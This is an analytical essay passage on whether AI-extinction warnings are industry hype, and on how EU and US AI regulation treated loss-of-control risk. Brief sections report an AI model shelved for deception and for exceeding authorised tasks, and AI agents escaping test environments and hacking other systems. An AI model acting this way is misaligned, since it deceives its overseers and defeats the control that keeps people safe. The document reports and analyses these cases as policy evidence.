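Other Europeans took a similar view. Laurence Devillers, a professor at the Sorbonne, supplied the title of DirectIndustry's *The Talk About Superintelligence Is Just Big Tech Marketing* (2025), and an essay in La Vie des idées (2025) linked the singularity to an ideology that serves Californian industry. Luciano Floridi cautioned against trusting people who have financial reasons to promise AI, a slightly different target from people who warn about it. Altman made such a promise when he said that AGI was "coming into view", a claim that academics disputed in Barfield (2025), *Startups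 and academics clash over whether superhuman AI is really 'coming into view'*. But promises and warnings both imply to investors that the product will be enormously powerful, so a seller might find either one useful.

### Motive and truth

The hype argument usually conflates three claims: that warnings of extinction advertise AI products, that they help companies steer or weaken regulation, and that the warnings are therefore false.

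The third claim doesn't follow from the other two, as an example from Leroux and Larivée shows. In September 2022 the head of Nvidia announced that Moore's law was dead, while launching a new range of graphics chips. Within days, the head of Intel announced that it was alive, while presenting new processors. Nvidia had other ways of making its chips faster, so it could declare the law dead without hurting its business, whereas Intel wanted investors to believe that it could keep shrinking components. Leroux and Larivée ask whom to believe. Both companies had a commercial motive, but their claims can't both be false, so a commercial motive isn't enough to make a claim false, and the only way to settle the question is to look at transistors.

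Still, a motive does affect how much someone's word is worth. The rule for updating on a warning is:

odds of danger after the warning = odds before × (chance of the warning if the danger is real ÷ chance of the warning if it isn't)

Suppose a chief executive would have a 90% chance of warning of extinction whether or not the danger were real, because the warning sells software either way. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so the warning shouldn't change a listener's estimate of the danger. It would count against the danger only if executives were more likely to warn about a harmless machine than a deadly one. That is possible, because a company that knew its product was deadly might keep quiet, as tobacco companies did. But anyone who reasons this way can't be reassured when companies say their products are safe.

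The hype argument is at most a reason to disregard claims from people with something to sell, and it doesn't apply to what anyone else says.

The first two claims are worth testing, and the second has two versions that people often confuse. In the first, companies want rules because a licence that costs millions keeps out smaller rivals. An academic quoted by the Science Media Centre in May 2023 had this in mind when advising people to watch for "anti-competitive special pleading". In the second, companies want to avoid rules, and talk about distant dangers so that politicians forget the nearer ones. The campaign group AlgorithmWatch takes this view in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*. It argues that the EU's AI Act, then under negotiation, threatened the companies' profits, and that talk of future risks made present ones look small and the companies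 look indispensable. It compares this with Musk's 2013 proposal for the hyperloop, a transport system that existed only in theory, which it says he promoted to stop a high-speed railway in California.

A critic who switches between versions of the hype argument can explain whatever a company does. If the company supports a law, it is keeping out rivals, and if it opposes the law, it is protecting its profits. Leroux and Larivée cite the philosopher Karl Popper against believers in the singularity, arguing that a theory with an answer for everything explains nothing. By the same standard, the hype argument has to make a prediction that could turn out to be false.

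### Who warned first?

The alarm about superintelligence began with people who had no AI products to sell, so it did not begin as advertising. Turing gave his warning in 1951 and Good wrote about the intelligence explosion in 1965, when there was hardly any AI industry. Bostrom was a philosopher at Oxford. OpenAI was founded in December 2015, a year after Hawking's warning on the BBC.

The founders of the companies took the idea from these people, and some founders held it before they had a product. Altman wrote on his blog in February 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He can't have been advertising ChatGPT, which was released more than seven years later. But he then helped to start a company to build the thing he feared, so Ganascia's image of the firefighter fits him quite well, provided it doesn't also imply that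 he invented the danger.

### One letter that cost money and one that didn't

The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign the March 2023 letter, which called for a pause that would have cost the leading companies a great deal. All three did sign the statement on extinction that May. The journalist David Meyer complained in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023) that the statement promoted the technology's power without committing the companies to anything.

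The best evidence for the hype argument from that year is that the executives endorsed the warning when it required nothing of them but declined to when it called for a pause. This doesn't prove that they were insincere, since each could have feared that rivals would ignore a pause, but it is what we would expect if the hype argument were right.

Two businessmen signed the pause letter, and both may have had commercial reasons to do so. Emad Mostaque ran Stability AI, which was well behind OpenAI and had less to lose from a pause in the most advanced work. Elon Musk had registered a new AI company, xAI, about two weeks before the letter was published. AlgorithmWatch points out that none of the companies paused, and suspects that the letter had another purpose. But a non-profit organisation wrote the letter, and most of the companies that ignored it had never asked for a pause.

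Both academics and executives signed the May statement. Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) listed Hinton and Yoshua Bengio before the executives, and also named philosophers, ethicists, legal scholars and physicists. According to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'*, academics and businesspeople made up most of the list, and many signatories worked at companies such as Google and Microsoft. The Herald reported that one signatory was Atoosa Kasirzadeh, then at Edinburgh, who specialises in the ethics of AI and so is very unlikely to have been trying to draw attention away from it. The executives were prominent but not the only signatories, and the press mostly led with them, as in the typical New York Times headline *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*.

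A signature also meant less than the headlines suggested, because not every signatory believed AI could cause human extinction. The American security expert Bruce Schneier signed, then explained in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* that he didn't think it could. He had taken the statement's comparison with pandemics and nuclear war to mean that AI was worth taking seriously but not worth a panic.

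Joanna Bryson wrote a blog post that May about the statement's timing. DW reports that the statement's organisers released it to coincide with a meeting in Sweden of the US-EU Trade and Technology Council, where politicians were expected to discuss regulating AI. Reuters reported (BusinessLIVE, 2023) that Altman had called the AI Act overregulation the week before and threatened to leave Europe, then reversed himself within days when politicians objected. He was due to meet European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen that Thursday.

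The sequence looks bad for Altman, but it is weaker evidence about the statement itself. Campaigners of every kind publish when politicians are meeting, so a group that sincerely wanted governments to act on extinction risk would have chosen the same week.

### Did the companies accept binding rules?

Altman publicly asked for regulation throughout that spring. He told the US Senate that it was essential and supported government licences for the makers of the most advanced models. He and two colleagues also proposed an international body like the one that monitors nuclear energy.

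OpenAI took a different position in private. Time magazine's *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, published in June 2023, used European Commission documents to show that OpenAI had argued in 2022 against treating general-purpose systems like its own as high-risk under the AI Act. OpenAI said GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system, although people could put it to high-risk uses. The text that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 did not class general-purpose systems as inherently high-risk.

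A company might honestly want rules about extinction without wanting rules about high-risk recruitment software, but that defence of OpenAI does not apply to California's SB 1047. The bill, which state senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, dealt with exactly the dangers that the executives had signed a statement about. It applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down, and answer in court if it caused mass casualties or comparable damage.

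| Company | What its leaders had said about the danger | Position on SB 1047 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Altman signed the extinction statement | Opposed |
| Google | Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed it | Opposed |
| Anthropic | Dario Amodei signed it | Asked for weaker enforcement, then said the benefits probably outweighed the costs |
| xAI | Musk signed the pause letter | Musk supported it |
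| Meta | Its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, dismissed the danger | Opposed |

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to Wiener that the federal government should handle such risks and that the bill would slow innovation and drive talent out of California. AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* observes that in just fifteen months Altman went from calling regulation "essential" to lobbying against what the institute considers a minor safety provision.

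The fight over SB 1047 counts against the idea that OpenAI wanted rules to keep out small rivals. The bill's $100 million threshold would have exempted nearly all of them, so it would have suited a company that wanted to be regulated alongside a few other giants. OpenAI's conduct fits the other version, in which companies support regulation in general but resist specific rules. Anthropic's conduct fits neither version neatly. It weakened the bill by getting the state's power to sue before any harm had occurred cut back, then wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the result was probably worth having, but he vetoed it.

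The table suggests that a company's stated fear of extinction was a poor predictor of how it would lobby, though five companies are too few for statistics. More than a hundred current and former employees of the leading AI companies supported the bill, some against their own employers' position. Much of the alarm within the industry came from people who didn't set its lobbying strategy.

Lobbying over the AI Act continued after the alarm had faded. The Observer's *Brussels relaxes AI rules as Trump plays up to tech titans* (2025) describes the EU's decision that November to delay key parts of the law as a surrender to "fierce lobbying by big tech". By then the companies were getting concessions without talk of extinction, which makes it harder to believe that such talk was ever essential to their strategy.

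The hype argument is still being tested in Washington. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*, from December 2026, describes three major proposals before Congress, none of them law. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model, which is close to the licence that Altman said he supported in 2023. If OpenAI spends the coming year trying to defeat the bill, his earlier support will look like publicity, but if it backs the bill, the hype argument will have been wrong about something it should have predicted easily.

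A company that describes its product as dangerous may convince a government to restrict it, a risk that few advertising campaigns carry. According to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, the Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June 2026 to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July.

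### The share sale and the resignations

Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026. The Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* reports that it sold 980 million shares at $83 each, about $81 billion in total, and that the price rose 17% on the first day. No AI company has a stronger reputation for warning about its own technology. Two months before the IPO, its alignment science lead, Evan Hubinger, had personally estimated the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10%.

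Warnings of extinction evidently don't frighten investors away. It is much harder to tell whether they attract investors, because buyers could also look at Anthropic's products, customers and revenue. Separating the effects would require a company with equally good models that never mentioned extinction, and nobody has found a clean example. The sale shows that the people who issue the warnings have a very large financial interest in AI, and they are still building it, as Ganascia would expect.

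OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, which cost the company money, counts against the charge of hype. The model was due for release in October 2026, and Reuters reported the decision that September in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported trouble staying within authorised tasks and more deception. A company that used safety only as a slogan would have had good reason to release the model and keep quiet about the test results.

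The evidence is weaker than it looks, though. Ordinary commercial caution could explain the decision, because a model that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is a bad product as well as a dangerous one. The delay was also short; GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November.

The resignations are harder to explain as marketing. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81*. By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary. On 8 October, Bengio published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*.

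These warnings do not help the companies. Coxon attacked his employer two months before the largest share sale on record, and Bengio was trying to deprive the industry of some of its most sought-after staff. People who resign may be motivated by fame, a grievance or a new job, and they may keep shares they have already earned. According to the hype argument, though, alarm should flatter the companies, and these people said that the companies were the problem. Ganascia had been saying so since 2017. He and Coxon would disagree about whether a machine can escape human control, but they agree that people should not simply trust Altman with AI.

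### Dismissal was good for business too

On 18 July 2023, seven weeks after the extinction statement, BCS, the British chartered institute for IT, published an open letter. Taylor (2023), in *A.I. experts downplay 'nightmare scenario of evil robot overlords'*, reports that more than 1,370 people signed it, including company founders, chief executives and academics, most of them in Britain. The signatories wanted to "counter 'A.I. doom'" and said that AI "is not an existential threat to humanity".

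The signatories also called for strong regulation, international collaboration and a code of conduct, but they had interests as plain as Altman's. Founders and chief executives who use AI benefit if the public sees it as a "trusted co-pilot", as BCS's head, Rashik Parmar, called it. BCS dismissed the pause as unrealistic and said it would help bad actors. Parmar's preferred safeguard was for "licensed and ethical professionals" to create and manage AI, and BCS certifies IT professionals.

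Seth Baum, an American researcher on catastrophic risk, anticipated this in his 2018 paper *Superintelligence Skepticism as a Political Tool*, reprinted in the collection *AI and the Singularity*. He argued that AI companies might one day have a strong profit motive to play down superintelligence and so avoid regulation. He drew on the history of tobacco and global warming, where companies had paid to spread doubt. He thought most scepticism about superintelligence at the time was honest, and nothing suggests that Ganascia, Floridi or Bryson were being dishonest.

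By 2023 some people in business were making the sceptics' arguments, sometimes in nearly the same words. The head of Mistral, a French competitor of OpenAI, called his rivals' fascination with AGI "very religious" (Fortune, 2024), much as Floridi had called it a church. Mistral had also opposed binding rules for the kind of model it sells. In California, LeCun opposed SB 1047, a bill his employer would have had to comply with, arguing that existential risk was an illusion.

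The American investor Marc Andreessen went further and adopted the hype argument. In *Why AI Will Save the World*, an essay of June 2023, he called the idea of AI deciding to kill humanity a "category error". He then borrowed a comparison from the economics of regulation. Baptists campaigned for laws against selling alcohol because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers liked those laws because they could profit from illegal sales. He compared the sincere people who feared AI to the Baptists, and the chief executives who wanted licences to the bootleggers.

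Andreessen's firm invests in AI companies and would profit if governments left them alone. In August 2025 it backed Leading the Future, a political fund that started with more than $100 million and opposes strict state laws on AI. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, also backed the fund, although his company had warned of the danger that Andreessen had dismissed.

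## Did the dismissals shape European AI policy?

Arguments against taking superintelligence seriously could also have reached lawmakers without investors or lobbyists. Three of the six main critics, Luciano Floridi, Mark Coeckelbergh and Virginia Dignum, sat on the expert group that advised the European Commission on AI from 2018. The EU's main texts on AI over the next few years contained very little about machines escaping human control, and the critics may have had something to do with that. The best-documented cut of such material came earlier, in the European Parliament, and there is no sign that any of the critics was involved.

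### "The survival of the species"

In May 2016, Mady Delvaux, a member of the European Parliament from Luxembourg, drafted a resolution titled *Recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (Delvaux, 2016). She wrote that AI could surpass human intellect "within the space of a few decades", and that if people did not prepare for this, it might challenge their capacity to control their own creation and perhaps even "to ensure the survival of the species". These statements were in a recital, part of the opening of a resolution that gives reasons for its requests.

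That October, several members, including Delvaux herself, proposed changes to the sentence, which the European Parliament published:

| Who | Proposed change |
|---|---|
| Marietje Schaake, Kaja Kallas and Matthijs van Miltenburg | Delete the whole sentence |
| Axel Voss | Keep the possibility that AI surpasses people, but cut everything about control and survival |
| Angel Dzhambazki | Say that the challenge could arise "at some future point" if nobody monitors AI closely |
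| Notis Marias | Say that AI could surpass people "to some degree" |
| Mady Delvaux | Replace "a few decades" with "a long-term perspective" |

The European Parliament adopted its resolution *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* on 16 February 2017. The final wording combines Delvaux's vaguer date with Voss's cut. It keeps only the possibility that "in the long-term, AI could surpass human intellectual capacity", without describing what might happen next.

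The members gave no reasons for these amendments. They may have found the sentence implausible, or thought it out of place in a text about liability for damage caused by robots. In another amendment, Marias cited Stephen Hawking, rather than any of the ethicists, on the dangers of AI.

Parliament removed the draft's most alarming reason for acting but asked for more of what an alarmed person would want. In her draft, Delvaux had asked for research programmes with "short-term verification of the outcomes", to find out what the real risks were. In the adopted text, Parliament asks for research into "possible long-term risks" and calls it essential that humans keep control over intelligent machines "at all times". International Business Times had already taken the committee's approval of the report that January as a sign that European lawmakers were listening to Nick Bostrom.

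The resolution was not binding. According to EU Reporter's *Robots and artificial intelligence* (2017), it passed by 396 votes to 123, with 85 abstentions, and the Commission could refuse its requests if it gave reasons.

### Electronic persons

The resolution became famous for a different passage. Under EU law at the time, someone injured by a faulty product had to prove the damage, the defect and the link between them. If a care robot leaves the factory in good order, then learns dangerous behaviour from its surroundings and breaks a patient's arm, the patient may be unable to point to a defect, and neither the maker nor the owner may have been able to foresee the accident. Parliament feared that in such cases the ordinary rules would not identify who had to pay.

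The resolution asked the Commission to consider six solutions, including compulsory insurance and a compensation fund. The last was to create a legal status for robots "in the long run", so that the most sophisticated could be "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause". Supporters compared this with the legal personality of companies, which can also own money and be held liable in court. The resolution also stated that, for the present, a human had to be held responsible.

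Nathalie Nevejans, a law professor at the Université d'Artois, had already attacked the idea of electronic personhood in *European Civil Law Rules in Robotics* (Nevejans, 2016), a study for Parliament's legal affairs committee. She argued that if a person stands behind the robot, as people stand behind a company, the law can deal with that person directly and the electronic person is pointless. If nobody does, the law would be treating a machine without a will of its own as a legal actor. She thought insurance would compensate victims better, and she blamed the proposal on a "fanciful vision of the robot, inspired by science-fiction novels and cinema".

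In April 2018 she organised an open letter to the Commission. *Europe divided over robot 'personhood'* (Delcker, 2018) reported 156 signatories from 14 countries, while *Is there any legal liability for robots?* in UP' Magazine gives 220. The signatories argued that the proposal overrated even the most advanced robots and rested on "a robot perception distorted by Science-Fiction and a few recent sensational press announcements" (quoted in Gizmodo). They also said that a robot with the status of a natural person would acquire human rights, and that one with the status of a company or a trust would still need a human to run it. UP' Magazine reproduces the argument in full.

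Noel Sharkey, who would later call talk of extinction a distraction in 2023, signed the letter and told Delcker that electronic personhood was "a slimy way of manufacturers getting out of their responsibility". Sanja Dogramadzi of the Bristol Robotics Laboratory, where Alan Winfield worked, also signed, according to TechSPARK's *Bristol AI experts say rights for robots could be dangerous for humanity* (2018). Nevejans belonged to the CNRS ethics committee, which Jean-Gabriel Ganascia chaired. The letter's case also resembles Joanna Bryson's argument against treating robots as persons.

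The letter is about liability and what robots could do in 2018. It doesn't mention superintelligence or deny that a future machine could escape control. This is therefore hard to count as a victory for the people who dismissed superintelligence, even though they used the same phrase, "science fiction", and moved in the same circles.

Nevejans herself took that possibility seriously, and on the question of control she was closer to Bostrom than to Floridi. In her 2016 study she wrote that warnings from Hawking, Elon Musk and Bill Gates had revived old fears of robots, "and not without justification". Other members were about to cut Delvaux's point about keeping control of AI, but Nevejans called it "worth reiterating". She suggested that a European agency identify and regulate research that could endanger humanity, such as work on self-replicating robots. In *Robotics and AI Open Letter to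 the European Commission*, she appealed for signatures and said she had written the letter "on the model of Elon Musk's".

The letter's signatories got the outcome they wanted on personhood. Nevejans had aimed the letter at the Commission's forthcoming AI strategy, which appeared later that month and did not propose electronic persons. Planète Robots (2019) reports that the Commission's expert group also advised against legal personality. In October 2020 Parliament itself declared, in a resolution drafted by Voss, that AI systems have no legal personality.

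However, the letter may have faced little resistance. The Commission had never adopted the idea, and Delvaux was not sure she believed in it. According to Agence Europe's *European Parliament does not want to give robots human rights*, she replied that Parliament had only asked the Commission to analyse the consequences.

### Fifty-two experts

The Commission appointed its High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence in June 2018, with 52 members from companies, universities and campaign groups. The three critics served alongside people who worried that superintelligence could cause human extinction. One was Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype and then co-founded both Huw Price's centre at Cambridge and the Future of Life Institute. Thomas Metzinger, who later called for a moratorium on research that could produce machines capable of suffering, was also a member.

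In December 2018 the group published draft ethics guidelines with a short passage on potential longer-term concerns. Its examples were artificial consciousness, artificial moral agents, and AGI that recursively improves itself without supervision, which I. J. Good called an intelligence explosion. The group called these speculative and probably very distant, but argued that a very unlikely harm could still deserve attention if it was large enough, which is essentially Price's rule. The group also acknowledged that its members had not agreed on how concerning the items in the passage were, and invited public comment.

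The final guidelines, published on 8 April 2019, kept a shorter version of the passage, with a reference to "black swans" and a call for regular assessments. The examples had moved to a footnote, where the group wrote that some people counted AGI and superintelligence among the long-term concerns, while many others considered them "unrealistic". None of the guidelines' seven requirements for trustworthy AI dealt with machines more capable than people.

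Metzinger published his account of the drafting, *Ethics washing made in Europe*, in the Berlin newspaper Der Tagesspiegel the same day. He counted four ethicists among the 52 members. He and a colleague had to draw up "red lines", things that nobody in Europe should ever do with AI. Their list included lethal autonomous weapons, state scoring of citizens, and AI that people can no longer understand and control.

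Metzinger said that Pekka Ala-Pietilä, the former Nokia executive who chaired the group, gently asked him whether the phrase "non-negotiable" could be removed. Industry representatives, joined by members who wanted a "positive vision", then insisted on removing the phrase "red lines" altogether. The published text uses "critical concerns" instead. Metzinger called the result lukewarm, short-sighted and deliberately vague, though he also thought it was the best document of its kind in the world.

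Metzinger's account comes from someone who lost the argument, and he overstated one of his complaints. He said the guidelines ignored long-term risks, but they include a paragraph and a footnote about them. The following month, Floridi gave a much more favorable view of the guidelines in Nature Machine Intelligence. His article isn't a reply to Metzinger's charges, but it shows that members disagreed about what they had produced.

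Metzinger's account is still the best evidence of how a limit on uncontrollable AI disappeared from the text. He blamed industry and the wish for good news, and did not accuse Floridi, Coeckelbergh or Dignum of removing it.

The published texts do not show who asked for "unrealistic", but Floridi's contribution to the guidelines is much easier to document. He had chaired AI4People, a project that reduced dozens of existing ethical principles to five, with Dignum among his co-authors. The expert group's draft used the same five, including "explicability", an unusual word meaning that people should be able to understand how a system works and who is responsible for it. The word is still in the final version.

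### A law about uses

In April 2021 the Commission proposed the AI Act, the EU's first general law on AI. Its structure came from product safety law, in which the rules for a product depend on its intended use. The proposal banned a few uses, such as social scoring by public authorities, and imposed strict duties on a list of high-risk ones, such as choosing job applicants or assessing credit. It also required chatbot providers to make sure users knew they were dealing with a machine, and added no duties for most other software.

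For high-risk systems, the Commission required human oversight, including the ability to interrupt a system with a "stop" button or something similar. This rule is sensible for a machine that doesn't interfere with the button, but the drafters did not have in mind a system that would block it, like the paperclip program.

The design also left a more immediate gap for language models, which have no single intended purpose because they can write a birthday poem, sort job applications or help plan a cyberattack. The proposal would have placed strict duties on a company that sold recruitment software, but possibly none on the company that built the underlying model.

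EU governments began to discuss the gap in late 2021, a year before ChatGPT's release, and the Future of Life Institute urged them to close it. At first the governments worried mainly about general systems that someone might put to a high-risk use. In June 2023 Parliament proposed direct duties for the makers of large models, but it described the risks in terms of health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy.

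On 13 September 2023, the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, read out the one-sentence statement from that May in her State of the Union address to the European Parliament, including the words "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". Members of the same parliament had cut a much more hesitant sentence seven years earlier. Price lists the president's lectern there among the surprising places the subject had reached.

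Negotiators agreed on the AI Act that December. The version adopted in 2024 keeps the 2021 structure and adds separate rules for general-purpose models. The strictest apply to models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes a model has if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Makers of these models have to test them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

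The word "superintelligence" does not appear in the Act, but some of the concerns associated with it do. One recital mentions "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" and models that copy themselves or train other models. Lawmakers included discrimination and disinformation in the same recital, though this doesn't show how attention was divided elsewhere.

A recital explains a law without imposing duties. The details came in July 2025 with the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the law. Signatories have to assess four risks in their most advanced models: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The Code defines loss of control as people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". It lists deception, resistance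 to changes of goal, and power-seeking among the possible sources of this risk.

These are steps 3 and 4 of the case for concern, written into a document that regulators use. Yoshua Bengio chaired one of the groups that drafted the Code, and Schaake, who had proposed deleting Delvaux's sentence in 2016, chaired another. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code, Meta refused, and Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

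The Commission has been able to enforce the rules since 2 August 2026. The Next Web reported that month that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine their makers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly by the end of the month. Reuters, which carried the story, said both companies had disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems.

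The investigations could expose a weakness that the Act inherited from product law. According to The Next Web's report in October, some lawyers argue that the law doesn't cover such tests because of an exemption for research. Regulators can reasonably wait until a toaster goes on sale, but AI agents may pose a danger in the laboratory, before there is any product to inspect.

### What explains the silence?

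The EU said little about losing control of AI between Parliament's resolution of 2017 and von der Leyen's speech of 2023. The United States took a similar approach even though European ethicists such as Floridi and Ganascia had less influence there, which suggests that they were not the reason for the EU's approach. In October 2016, a White House report on preparing for AI concluded that long-term worries about superintelligence should have little impact on current policy.

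The state of the technology explains much of it. No AI model in 2018 came near the Act's threshold of 10²⁵ calculations. Even GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, took only about 3 × 10²³, roughly a thirtieth of that. Officials who looked at existing models would have found none that the later rules could apply to. But this can't explain everything, because AI was even weaker in 2016, when Delvaux wrote about the survival of the species.

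The difference may lie in the kind of text. Delvaux was drafting a non-binding resolution and could speculate freely, while the Commission was writing law and already had a way of regulating machines. According to The Parliament Magazine's *Civil law rules on robotics*, the Commission answered the 2017 resolution by pointing to legislation that already applied to robots, including the Machinery Directive and the General Product Safety Directive. This tradition also explains why the 2021 proposal had no rules for general-purpose models, which the ethicists' influence does not explain. The critics wanted governments to tackle bias and misinformation, so someone who had listened only to them would have had no reason to leave out rules against those harms.

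Metzinger reported witnessing industry pressure, and Delvaux's draft gave companies other reasons to object. Prodhan (2016) reported in *Europe's robots to become 'electronic persons' under draft plan* that robot owners might have to pay social security for their robots. The German engineering association VDMA complained that the plan was too complicated and came too early. Companies later also lobbied over the AI Act. Such pressure can explain why texts became weaker, but it explains less well why the subject of control came back in 2023, when companies were lobbying harder than ever.

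Events in 2023 are the best evidence that the critics had limited influence on policy. Most of them had not changed their minds, and several repeated their objections in the press that spring. Yet less than four months after the statement on extinction, the head of the Commission quoted it with approval. Similarly, Floridi, Winfield, Sharkey and Bryson had all taught in Britain and spoken often in public, but the British government still organised a summit largely about the dangers they had dismissed. In both places, the technology had changed, and a larger number of prominent scientists were alarmed by it.

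Scientists have continued to make the hype argument to the Commission. CADE's *Scientists urge European Commission to retract “unscientific” AI claims* describes an open letter about a May 2025 budget speech in which Commission President Ursula von der Leyen suggested that AI could approach human reasoning as early as the following year. The signatories asked her to withdraw the claim, which they said relied on promotional statements by technology executives. The Commission's reported plans to investigate two leading companies suggest that it can distrust executives and worry about control at the same time.

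The dismissals may still have had an effect. The most likely place is the expert group's footnote, because three of the critics served on the group and "unrealistic" is close to what Floridi had been writing for years. They may also have influenced policy less directly. If an official in 2018 thought that raising superintelligence would make them look foolish, they would have left it out of the first draft, and nobody would have needed to propose an amendment to remove it. Published drafts would not reveal this influence, because there would be no deletion to find.

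Even if the dismissals strongly influenced the early texts, they would have done limited damage to the law itself, because the guidelines were voluntary and negotiators had added the rules on systemic risk before the AI Act applied to anyone. The dismissals could have done more harm by delaying preparation. Parliament asked for research into long-term risks in 2017, and each year without it left regulators with less evidence to use when they had to write the Code. Judging how much of that delay the critics caused would require knowing what was said inside the Commission and the expert group. Members' comments on the drafts between December 2018 and April 2019 would be a good place to start, since they could show who wanted superintelligence in a footnote and why.
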